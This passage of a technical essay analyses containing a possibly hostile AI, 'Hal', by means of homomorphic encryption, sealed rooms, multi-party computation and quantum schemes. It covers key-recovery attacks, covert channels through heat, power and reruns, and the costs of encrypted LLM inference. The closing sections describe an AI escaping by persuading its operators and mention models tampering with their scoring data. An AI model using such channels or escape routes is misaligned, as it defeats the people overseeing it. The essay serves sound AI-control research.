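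The same trick turns an encryption of 0 into an encryption of a key entry. It was harmless in the circular-security proof because nobody decrypted the result.

The toy scheme has four possible messages, so one decryption can reveal two key entries. For example, the vector (48, 32, 0) decrypts to s₁ + 2s₂. A CKKS decryption can reveal much more, because the secret key is a polynomial with small coefficients and decryption returns a whole polynomial without rounding off the low digits. In *CCA attack resistance of the CKKS scheme*, a thread on OpenFHE's forum, Svetlana asked how many decryptions an attacker would need to recover a CKKS key, and the answer was one. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair (c₀, c₁) that decrypts to c₀ + c₁s, so the pair (0, 1) decrypts to s, the whole key.

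An attacker doesn't even have to construct anything. The evaluation key contains encryptions of the secret key, and the attacker could submit those.

Releasing only one bit also limits the damage from altered ciphertexts, because the earlier bound still holds and each decrypted bit at most doubles an attacker's chance of finding the key. A tampered output can make a one-bit box reveal one entry of its key, but not the rest.

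### What chosen-ciphertext security can offer

Cryptographers model such attackers by adding a decryption service to the security game. In the strongest version, CCA2, the attacker may have any ciphertext except the challenge decrypted, both before and after receiving the challenge.

No homomorphic scheme can meet this standard. The attacker adds an encryption of 0 to the challenge, which produces a different ciphertext of the same message, and asks for its decryption. The referee has to provide it, which reveals the message encrypted in the challenge. *On CCA-Secure Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Loftus, May and colleagues, 2010) already described this limit as well known.

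In the weaker version, CCA1, the attacker loses access to decryption before receiving the challenge. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack, after an intruder who uses the key holder's machine during lunch. CCA1 security would protect operators who had tested their equipment under a key, and perhaps decrypted some tampered results, before using that key to encrypt Hal.

Most homomorphic schemes are not even CCA1 secure. *On the IND-CCA1 Security of FHE Schemes* (2022) surveyed the known schemes and found none that met CCA1. It also argued that bootstrapping rules out CCA1 security, because an attacker can ask for the decryption of the published key material. Two recent constructions avoid this problem in different ways.

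Nguyen's GG-GSW scheme is based on the leveled form of GSW, which publishes no encryption of its secret key, so an attacker has none to submit. Nguyen adds a gadget trapdoor, a short secret matrix that makes certain LWE equations easy for its owner to solve, and leaves the homomorphic operations unchanged. In March 2026, Nguyen presented a proof that the scheme is CCA1-secure under ordinary LWE. In a September revision, Nguyen withdrew that proof as incorrect and replaced it with one that relies on a new assumption, delayed-target LWE.

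Some evidence supports the new assumption. It follows from ordinary LWE if one also accepts a "knowledge assumption" (roughly, that anyone who can produce certain valid objects must know the secret values behind them). Nguyen also derives it from another lattice problem for a restricted range of parameters, using a quantum reduction. But cryptanalysts have had less than three months to attack it. The scheme takes about as much computation as GSW, which is much slower than BFV or CKKS.

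Yang and colleagues published their scheme in 2025 and a major revision of it in August 2026. The scheme allows bootstrapping and assumes only circular-secure LWE, as ordinary FHE does. It works by refusing to decrypt anything that comes without a valid proof:

1. The person encrypting a message encrypts it under two different keys and attaches a proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message.
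2. The evaluator runs the computation on both copies and produces a short proof that the two results came from the same circuit and from valid inputs.
3. The key holder checks this proof, and decrypts one of the two results only if the proof is valid.

An encrypted key entry from the evaluation key has no such proof, so the key holder rejects it.

For the harder second step, Yang and colleagues put every intermediate ciphertext into a hash tree, a structure that commits the evaluator to a long list through one short value. The evaluator then proves that each ciphertext on the list is either a valid input or the result of a gate applied to two earlier ones. The proofs available from LWE guarantee only one of these statements at a time, so the construction adds further trees that check each ciphertext under another layer of FHE to locate the first invalid one. The scheme also runs every gate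 twice. For now, it shows what is possible from LWE but can't be used for long computations.

CCA1 security doesn't cover the decryption a box needs most, which is of an answer computed from Hal's ciphertext. It allows decryption of arbitrary ciphertexts, but only ones that can't depend on the challenge. Yang and colleagues prove a stronger property that also permits decryptions after the challenge, but only of results computed from other ciphertexts. IND-CPA-D allows the key holder to decrypt a result that depends on Hal's ciphertext, provided that the evaluator computed it honestly. GG-GSW also offers this for computations written as branching programs. A box therefore needs an IND-CPA-D-secure scheme and some way to establish that the evaluation was honest.

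### Learning the key from requests for a rerun

An attacker can learn from a decryption without seeing the result. *vr2FHE* (Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues) describes a client who pays a server for each correct answer and asks for a free rerun if an answer makes no sense. A malicious server can alter its answers and observe which ones lead the client to request a rerun.

To find the first entry of the toy key, the server takes the ciphertext of the message 1, with vector (13, 50, 27), number 58 and error 2, and lowers the first entry of the vector by 7, from 13 to 6. The client computes 6 + 27 = 33 and subtracts it from 58. That leaves 25, which rounds to 32, so the client reads 2 instead of 1 and reports a problem. If the server instead lowers the second entry from 50 to 43, the result stays the same because the second key entry is 0. The client reads 1 and reports nothing.

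A complaint therefore means that the key entry is 1. Silence usually means that it is 0, but a 1 can also produce silence. If the original error had been −2, lowering the first entry by 7 would have brought the noise to only 5, and the client would have noticed nothing. The server doesn't know the sign of the error, so it tries each key entry several times, with different ciphertexts and alterations in both directions.

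Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested an attack that finds the errors first. The server adds varying amounts to the last number of a ciphertext. In the toy example, adding 5 to 58 still gives the right message but adding 6 does not, so the error is 2. Once the server knows enough errors, it can solve the equations for the key. The table shows their results for five random keys per library, with a simulated client.

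| Attack | Library | Entries in the key | Altered results sent | Complaints | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the errors first | FHEW | 500 | 5,043–5,251 | 2,034–2,101 | Under 2 minutes |
| Finding the errors first | TFHE | 630 | 22,419–22,584 | 9,409–9,596 | 17–19 minutes |
| Testing key entries directly | FHEW | 500 | 7,296–7,397 | 247–255 | About 8 minutes |
| Testing key entries directly | TFHE | 630 | 4,502–4,654 | 306–323 | Under 2 minutes |

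In the direct attack, the client complains once for each key entry that isn't 0, so the server can identify the entries that are 0, about half the key, by the lack of a complaint.

A few hundred complaints might go unnoticed in a large system. Chaturvedi and colleagues imagine a bank that queries an encrypted database 100,000 times a minute. The server returns the matching rows with an encrypted count of them, and the bank's software repeats the query if the count is wrong. If the server altered ten counts a minute, it would have the key in under eight hours, and at most 0.01% of queries would fail.

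An earlier attack by Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) needed between 9,073 and 31,948 queries. It also used timing, on the theory that how long a homomorphic operation takes depends on the errors inside the ciphertexts. Such a dependence would undermine the whole case for a box, but it would also mean that LWE was easier than cryptographers believe, because anyone who holds a ciphertext can run the operation and time it. The cryptographer Michael Walter criticized the timing claim, and the group defended its work in *Demystifying the comments made on “A Practical Full Key Recovery Attack”* (2022). Walter's position looks much stronger. Later attacks recover the same keys without timing, so the client's reactions are enough.

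### Proving that the evaluation was honest

A client can avoid these attacks by checking each result before decrypting it. The server attaches a short proof that it ran the agreed computation on the agreed ciphertexts, and anyone can check the proof without the secret key. If the check fails, the client can safely complain, because the server could have run the same check and so learns nothing from the complaint.

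If a server's proof covers the final ciphertext, an altered result fails the check and the client never decrypts it. This holds even in the case Chaturvedi and colleagues raise as an objection, where the server computes and proves everything honestly and then alters the result before sending it. The server, or someone interfering with the network, can still prevent the client from getting an answer. The proposal by Chaturvedi and colleagues verifies results with a hash tree and lets the client repair some alterations instead of asking for a rerun.

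The main obstacle is the resources that proofs require. *Northstar* (Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems for proving a single TFHE bootstrapping, including an earlier system from Zama and one called HasteBoots.

| System | Making the proof | Checking it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zama | 25 minutes | 4 ms | 0.2 MB |
| HasteBoots, faster version | 3.25 s | 227 ms | 162.5 MB |
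| HasteBoots, more compact version | 106 s | 5 ms | 4.9 MB |
| Yeoh and colleagues | 7.3 s | 32 ms | 0.84 MB |

Computing one NAND gate with the same parameters takes 71 milliseconds, so even in the newest system, proving a gate takes about 100 times as long as computing it. A run of 2³⁰ gates would take about two and a half years on one such processor, and proving each gate separately would take about 250 years. The proofs would fill 900 terabytes, and checking them one by one would take almost half as long as redoing the computation. A practical system would have to combine the proofs into one for the whole run.

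Proofs for CKKS have also become faster. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) reports proving times of a few minutes on one processor thread, partly estimated, for small neural networks with 48 to 192 ciphertext multiplications. The method it improved on needed an estimated 25 seconds on 48 threads for a single multiplication. A modern language model performs billions of multiplications per word, although CKKS can pack thousands of them into one ciphertext operation.

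Computing the proof under encryption, along with the result, takes less work. The client then has to decrypt the proof to check it, and its reaction to a bad proof becomes another source of information. Cascudo and colleagues warn that such schemes are vulnerable for this reason, and Yeoh and colleagues note that they leak at least one bit of the plaintext.

### Whether Hal can steer a fault

Some memory chips flip bits when a program reads neighboring cells rapidly, and attackers have used this to take over ordinary computers. Hal can't do the same, because it controls neither the addresses that the evaluator reads nor the bits in the ciphertexts.

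The proof about emissions also covers faults, so Hal can't make faults noticeably more common than a program that does nothing would. When a fault occurs, Hal might notice that its memory has changed, but it could react only inside the encryption.

If the encryption key is public, an accomplice who controls the evaluator can also write messages into Hal's memory, or replace Hal with another program and submit that program's output for decryption. A careful designer would have kept the encrypted key bits separate from Hal's inputs, but the accomplice could connect them. The checks on the interpreter are useful only if the evaluator runs that interpreter.

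Operators who own the hardware probably don't need a cryptographic proof. They can run Hal on two separate machines, starting from the same ciphertexts, and compare the machines' memories at fixed intervals. Evaluation is deterministic, so the ciphertexts should match bit for bit if both machines use integer arithmetic and the same random numbers for any sanitization. Floating-point versions of TFHE may round differently on different processors. Running Hal twice doubles the computation, whereas a proof would multiply it by 100. An accomplice would then have to make identical changes on both machines to avoid detection.

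### When to run the program again

If the two machines' results differ, the operators can go back to the last point where the results matched and continue from there, as often as necessary. The decision to go back depends only on ciphertexts that an observer may already have, and Hal has no influence over it.

After decryption, however, the operators' reactions can leak information. If they rerun Hal whenever its answer looks like nonsense, Hal can produce nonsense on purpose, and anyone who can see the data center's power draw will notice the rerun. This sends one bit from Hal to the outside world, much as Hal can send a bit by leaving its halt flag at 0 when operators extend unfinished runs. If someone has tampered with the output ciphertext, the same rerun may reveal a bit of the key.

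Such a rerun would also be pointless, because an honest evaluation of the same program on the same inputs, with a negligible failure rate, gives the same message every time. If the two machines agreed throughout, the nonsense almost certainly came from Hal, and a second run would repeat it.

The operators should therefore finish all their checks before they decrypt, and then accept the result. The decryption device should report "no" for anything other than a properly formed "yes", because a separate error message would give Hal a third possible signal. If the operators retry anyway, perhaps because they suspect the device itself is faulty, they should generate a new key, encrypt Hal afresh and count the decision to retry as one more released bit. An attacker would then get at most one complaint per key, which is too few for an attack that needs hundreds about the same key.

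## Other ways to close the same channels, and what they cost

Homomorphic encryption makes emissions from the machine running Hal useless to anyone without the key, but it slows the run by a factor of thousands or more, and the operators still have to shield the key holder's machine. They could instead run Hal unencrypted behind thick walls, split it among several machines, or try a quantum cipher whose security doesn't depend on an unproven assumption.

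### An ordinary computer in a sealed room

Some readers of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* preferred a plain sandbox that wipes its memory when the program finishes. One of them had far more trust in a system that denies access with a single bit flag than in a cryptosystem, and thought encryption would only leave more room for mistakes. Christiano replied that an AI might manipulate the hardware it runs on, and that the aim was to rule out all such concerns at once.

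In a later discussion, another commenter suggested one-way data links leading into Faraday cages, with isolated computers that the operators reset completely after each test. A Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. A one-way link, or data diode, can be an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. Ordinary network software confirms each packet it receives, and Hal could signal by delaying the confirmations. A diode prevents this because it can't carry confirmations back to the sender.

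The operators can also cut the power and release the answer at preset times, which hides when Hal finished. But Hal's instructions now run directly on the processor, so Hal can change the power draw from moment to moment. Constant-time code doesn't fix this, because it needs a cooperative programmer and doesn't hide power use.

Heat is an especially hard channel to close because it has to leave the room. Suppose Hal can switch a 10-kilowatt machine between full load and idling, and the cooling water passes through a ten-tonne tank to smooth out the changes. An hour at full load still warms the tank by almost a degree, which is enough to send about one bit per hour, or 8,760 bits a year. A heater that makes up the difference whenever the computer draws less power would hide most of this signal if it responded accurately enough.

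Shielding weakens a signal without removing it, so Lampson's warning about small effects applies. By a standard formula from information theory, a signal with a bandwidth of one megahertz and a millionth of the power of the background noise can carry about 1.4 bits per second, or about 45 million bits a year. Shielding that cuts the signal's power by a factor of a million reduces the yearly total to about 45 bits.

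The operators would have to know the signal's original strength and which kinds of signal to look for. Mordechai Guri has demonstrated two covert channels, ODINI and MAGNETO, that carry data from isolated computers through Faraday cages. They vary the processor's workload to produce low-frequency magnetic fields, which the metal doesn't stop. Hal could do the same in a sealed room, but not under homomorphic encryption, where it has no control over the workload.

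A sealed room is still far better than the usual commercial alternative, a secure enclave in a cloud provider's processor. Besides their side-channel problems, enclaves require users to trust the manufacturer, as Magri, Marsh and Gebheim point out in *Meeting in the Middle* (2026). Hal also runs at nearly full speed in a sealed room.

### Splitting the program among several machines

In a July 2026 comment on Christiano's post, Terrisse recommended secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute together on data that none of them can read. Terrisse's accompanying post, *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, describes a protocol from the 1980s that needs at least three machines.

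The protocol hides each number in a random line. To share the number 3 modulo 7, the person preparing the box picks a random slope, say 2, and computes 3 + 2x at x = 1, 2 and 3. Each machine receives one of the results, which are 5, 0 and 2. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share gives no information about the secret, because every possible secret has a slope that produces that share.

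Suppose the machines also hold shares of the number 1, made with slope 4. These are 5, 2 and 6.

- To add the two numbers, each machine adds its own shares. The results are 3, 2 and 1, which lie on the line 4 + 6x, and 4 is the correct sum.
- To multiply them, each machine multiplies its own shares. The results are 4, 0 and 5, which lie on the curve 3 + x². Its value at x = 0 is 3, the correct product.

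It takes three points to determine the curve, and another multiplication would produce a curve that needs still more, so the machines have to turn it back into a line. They make shares of a random number r that none of them knows, reveal the product plus r, and then each subtract their share of r from that sum. Multiplication, unlike addition, therefore requires messages between the machines.

Terrisse's demonstration ran a large pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, at about one second per step. The unprotected version was three times faster. But one computer simulated all three machines, so the timings include no network delay. Both versions also ran the same logic gates, so the factor of three leaves out the scanning and spare steps that an ordinary program would need once it was converted to a circuit for an evaluator.

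Even so, the protocol is much faster than homomorphic encryption for general programs. The read from a 4-megabyte memory described earlier takes about 35 million AND gates. In Terrisse's protocol, each machine sends six bits per AND gate to each of the others, or about 26 megabytes for the whole read. A 100-gigabit link carries that in about two milliseconds, and the machine can send two-thirds of it in advance. The same read takes 19 hours under homomorphic encryption at one gate per millisecond.

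Moving the machines farther apart adds delay. A message takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometer, so at that distance a circuit with 2³⁰ layers of AND gates would spend about an hour waiting for messages. If the machines were on opposite sides of the Earth, the wait would be 1.7 years, based on Terrisse's estimate of 0.05 seconds per message.

### An observer who can measure two machines

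Terrisse argues that nothing dangerous can happen at any of the three machines because of Hal, since each one handles only random-looking numbers. This is correct for any single machine, even against an observer with unlimited computing power, but an observer who measures two machines may be able to combine their shares.

Shares can even recombine by accident. Suppose two machines hold shares of a bit that are equal if the bit is 0 and different if it is 1. Both machines draw power from the same line, and handling a 1 takes one extra unit of power. The total extra power is either 0 or 2 units if the bit is 0, and always 1 unit if the bit is 1. The average is the same in both cases, but the power fluctuates more when the bit is 0.

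If the meter's noise has a standard deviation of 10 units, an observer needs roughly 180,000 readings to see this difference clearly, compared with 900 if one machine held the bit unshared. Hal can provide the extra readings by writing the same bit into 180,000 memory cells, each with fresh random shares. Hal can therefore use the combined emissions as a covert channel. With homomorphic encryption, an observer could measure every machine in the evaluation and still learn nothing.

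Because of this danger, Terrisse recommends keeping the machines at least one kilometer apart, but warns that this may not be enough. Researchers have confirmed covert channels that work at 87.5 meters and suspect that others reach hundreds of meters. Ideally, each machine would have its own guarded facility and Faraday cage, with a single secured wire to each of the others.

Those wires also need protection, because anyone who taps all of them can reconstruct the data. Ordinary encryption would bring back the unproven assumptions the protocol was supposed to avoid. One-time pads wouldn't, but each memory read would use up 26 megabytes of pad in each direction on every wire.

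Adding machines makes the observer's task harder. With 101 machines, the combined data from any 50 reveals nothing, so an observer would have to measure at least 51. However, the operators would have to connect 5,050 pairs of machines.

Multi-party computation therefore offers an unconditional guarantee for each machine on its own, but only a safety margin that depends on engineering for all of them together. It would suit operators who worry more about a breakthrough against lattice encryption than about an eavesdropper getting near two guarded buildings.

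### The quantum one-time pad

Terrisse's original plan relied on the quantum one-time pad, which encrypts each qubit with two random key bits. The first decides whether to flip the qubit, as in an ordinary one-time pad. The second decides whether to flip its phase, a property ordinary bits don't have. Without the key, the encrypted qubit looks completely random.

Liang (2013), in *Symmetric quantum fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security*, showed how to compute on such qubits with at most three times as many gates, but the evaluator has to use the secret key. For example, to rotate the hidden qubit by 30 degrees about one axis, the evaluator rotates the encrypted qubit by 30 degrees if a certain key bit is 0 and by −30 degrees if it is 1. Liang notes that only the key's owner can process the data correctly.

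The scheme is unsuitable for a box because an evaluator with the key could decrypt Hal, and its emissions could depend on both the key and Hal. Terrisse later found a separate flaw in the scheme. Liang's perfect secrecy applies only to outsiders who don't have the key. Liang also proved that the evaluator can do nothing useful to the data if the key stays the same and the evaluator doesn't use it.

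Terrisse described the flaw and a partial repair in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*. If a program returns to its starting state every two steps, the ciphertext does too, so an observer can tell it from a program that repeats every three. In the repair, one person updates the key while another updates the ciphertext, and the two never communicate. This works for Clifford gates, a family of operations that isn't enough to run every program. It also has the weakness of multi-party computation, because an observer who measures both people's machines could combine the key and the ciphertext.

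Terrisse then hoped to use another scheme, from Liang's *Quantum fully homomorphic encryption scheme based on universal quantum circuit* (2014), in which evaluation doesn't depend on the encryption key. But *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons, 2014) had already proved that no such scheme can be efficient if it hides the data perfectly, always gives the right answer and allows every computation.

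They showed that, under perfect secrecy, the reply must identify which computation the evaluator performed. There are (2ⁿ)! reversible operations on n bits, so the reply needs at least log₂((2ⁿ)!) qubits. That is about 8,769 qubits for 10 bits of data and more than 10¹⁶ for 50 bits.

Allowing a tiny leak, as statistical secrecy does, doesn't help much. Lai and Chung (2017) found in *On Statistically-Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* that the overhead is still exponential. *Limitations on Transversal Computation through Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2017) proves that communication must grow exponentially with input size. *Privacy and correctness trade-offs for information-theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (2022) derives further limits from oblivious transfer, a related cryptographic task.

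These theorems concern schemes that allow every computation, but a box needs only one, its public interpreter, so the counting argument doesn't rule out a perfectly secret box. But a simpler argument with an ordinary one-time pad suggests that such a box wouldn't be worth building.

Suppose the random pad happens to equal Hal's code. The encrypted code is then all zeros, so the evaluator sends back the same reply whatever Hal is. The key holder must still get Hal's answer from this reply and the pad, so the key holder's machine has to do all the work that depends on Hal. This coincidence is extremely unlikely, but the decryption procedure must still handle it. Yu and colleagues similarly conclude that in quantum schemes the computation has to take place on the key holder's side.

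### What homomorphic encryption costs in 2026

Real language models can now run under homomorphic encryption. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. This took 94.5 seconds on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor and 25.3 seconds on eight. In September, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had reported 366.4 seconds on one H100.

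An unencrypted run on one H100 should take about five milliseconds, roughly the time needed to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights from memory. The encrypted run is therefore about 20,000 times slower. This agrees with an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, which puts the slowdown at thousands to tens of thousands of times.

A 2024 essay against cryptographic boxes estimated that homomorphic encryption slows computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. That range fits neural networks but is too low for general programs, since Matsuoka and colleagues' encrypted processor is roughly a billion times slower than an ordinary chip. The essay also gave a formula in which the amount of computation doubles with each additional layer of the circuit. That can't be right for schemes with bootstrapping, which keeps the noise down with a fixed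 amount of computation per gate.

The measured times also understate how long a box would take, because the server in these systems knows the model's weights and only the prompt is encrypted. In a box, the weights are Hal, so they need encryption too. With the parameters in *Cachemir* (2026), another system for encrypted language models, a ciphertext takes up about 29 megabytes and holds 32,768 numbers. Eight billion encrypted weights would take up about 7 terabytes, the memory of 88 H100s. Multiplying two encrypted numbers also takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a public one.

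After processing the prompt, a language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If each token took 25 seconds, an answer of 10,000 tokens would take almost three days. *Cachemir* reduces the work per token by storing and reusing encrypted intermediate results.

A hostile model might also exploit the approximations. CKKS can only add and multiply, so Fan and colleagues replace functions such as exponentials with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range. They chose the ranges from samples of ordinary text and added safety margins, but note that the samples can't guarantee every input stays in range. Hal could deliberately produce inputs outside the range, and a box's designers would have to make sure the resulting errors didn't affect what the key holder sees.

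Multi-party computation isn't clearly faster for language models. PUMA, a multi-party system cited in *FESC* (2026), took five minutes to run the similar-sized LLaMA-7B, according to its paper's title. But PUMA is older, ran on different hardware, and also hides the model's weights. Fan and colleagues add that multi-party systems exchange large amounts of data throughout the run.

New chips may narrow the gap. Intel demonstrated one called Heracles in early 2026. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use* reports that it followed a five-year program. Heracles performs the basic operations of homomorphic encryption 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel Xeon processor, according to 3DTested's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*. The slowdown of 20,000 comes from graphics processors,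 which are already much faster than a Xeon at this work, so dividing it by about 5,000 to predict a slowdown of 4 would overstate the improvement. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes Heracles as more a proof of concept than a chip that is useful today.

| | Homomorphic encryption | Ordinary computer in a sealed room | Multi-party computation with three machines |
|---|---|---|---|
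| Power, heat and radiation during the run | Reveal nothing without the key | Weaker, but Hal can still modulate them | Reveal nothing from one machine, but may reveal data from two |
| Running time | Fixed number of steps | Fixed release time | Fixed number of steps |
| Memory addresses | Independent of Hal's data | Chosen by Hal, and may affect emissions | Independent of Hal's data |
| Noise in the output | Needs sanitization or a sealed decryption device | None | None |
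| Released answer | Needs a strict limit | Needs a strict limit | Needs a strict limit |
| Main way it could fail | An attack on the encryption, or a leaked key | An overlooked signal or a better sensor | An observer near two machines, or tapped wires |
| Slowdown | About 20,000 for a language model with public weights, about a billion for general programs | Almost none | About 3 compared with the same circuit, plus message delays |

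### Whether these channels matter

Christiano later doubted that this kind of boxing was important. In a discussion about offering prizes for better homomorphic encryption, Christiano didn't expect side-channel attacks by very sophisticated AI to be a major part of the problem. Christiano thought companies would probably deploy AI widely or use it heavily internally, where it could cause plenty of trouble, well before an AI used in such a limited way could transform anything.

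Christiano also thought even a tenfold slowdown would probably be unacceptable. With a 20,000-fold slowdown, an hour of computing takes more than two years. He expected simpler protections against side channels to be more useful, with a tiny fraction of the overhead. Operators could also be careful about how they use an AI's outputs and refuse to let it pursue plans they don't understand.

This is a strong argument against boxing AI systems that a company wants to sell. It is weaker when developers consider a system too dangerous to deploy but still want to test it or ask it one question. They might accept a long wait, but they would first have to explain why a sealed room wasn't enough.

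Supporters of encryption answer that it leaves the AI much less to attack. In one discussion, a commenter noted that some models already tamper with the data used to score them during training. An unencrypted AI could exploit any bug in the software and hardware that train it. Under homomorphic encryption, it can interfere only with what is inside the encrypted computation. But encryption doesn't stop an AI from persuading its operators to loosen its confinement. The same commenter expected a capable AI to take over everything inside the computation, show the operators whatever would persuade them, and then escape.

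Terrisse planned to build a box, but thought a superintelligence that wanted to get out would have about a 95% chance of finding a flaw, even if thousands of cryptographers agreed that the box was perfectly secure. Terrisse based this on the many cryptographic schemes that have failed through bad implementations or mistaken assumptions, and on the example of the 131-B2.

The 5% is a guess about unknown flaws in the quantum scheme, in which Terrisse found a serious flaw within months. It isn't an estimate for lattice-based encryption, which many more people have studied. The 131-B2 is a better warning about the key holder's machine than about the evaluator, as Terrisse partly recognized.

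A box that worked well could also do harm. Terrisse worried that fast encrypted computation would let people train dangerous AI on rented cloud computers without the provider or the authorities noticing. The 2024 essay raised the concern that whoever held the decryption key would decide when a superintelligent system entered the world, and proposed dividing the key among several countries or institutions. It estimated that running the box jointly would make it at least another hundred times slower.
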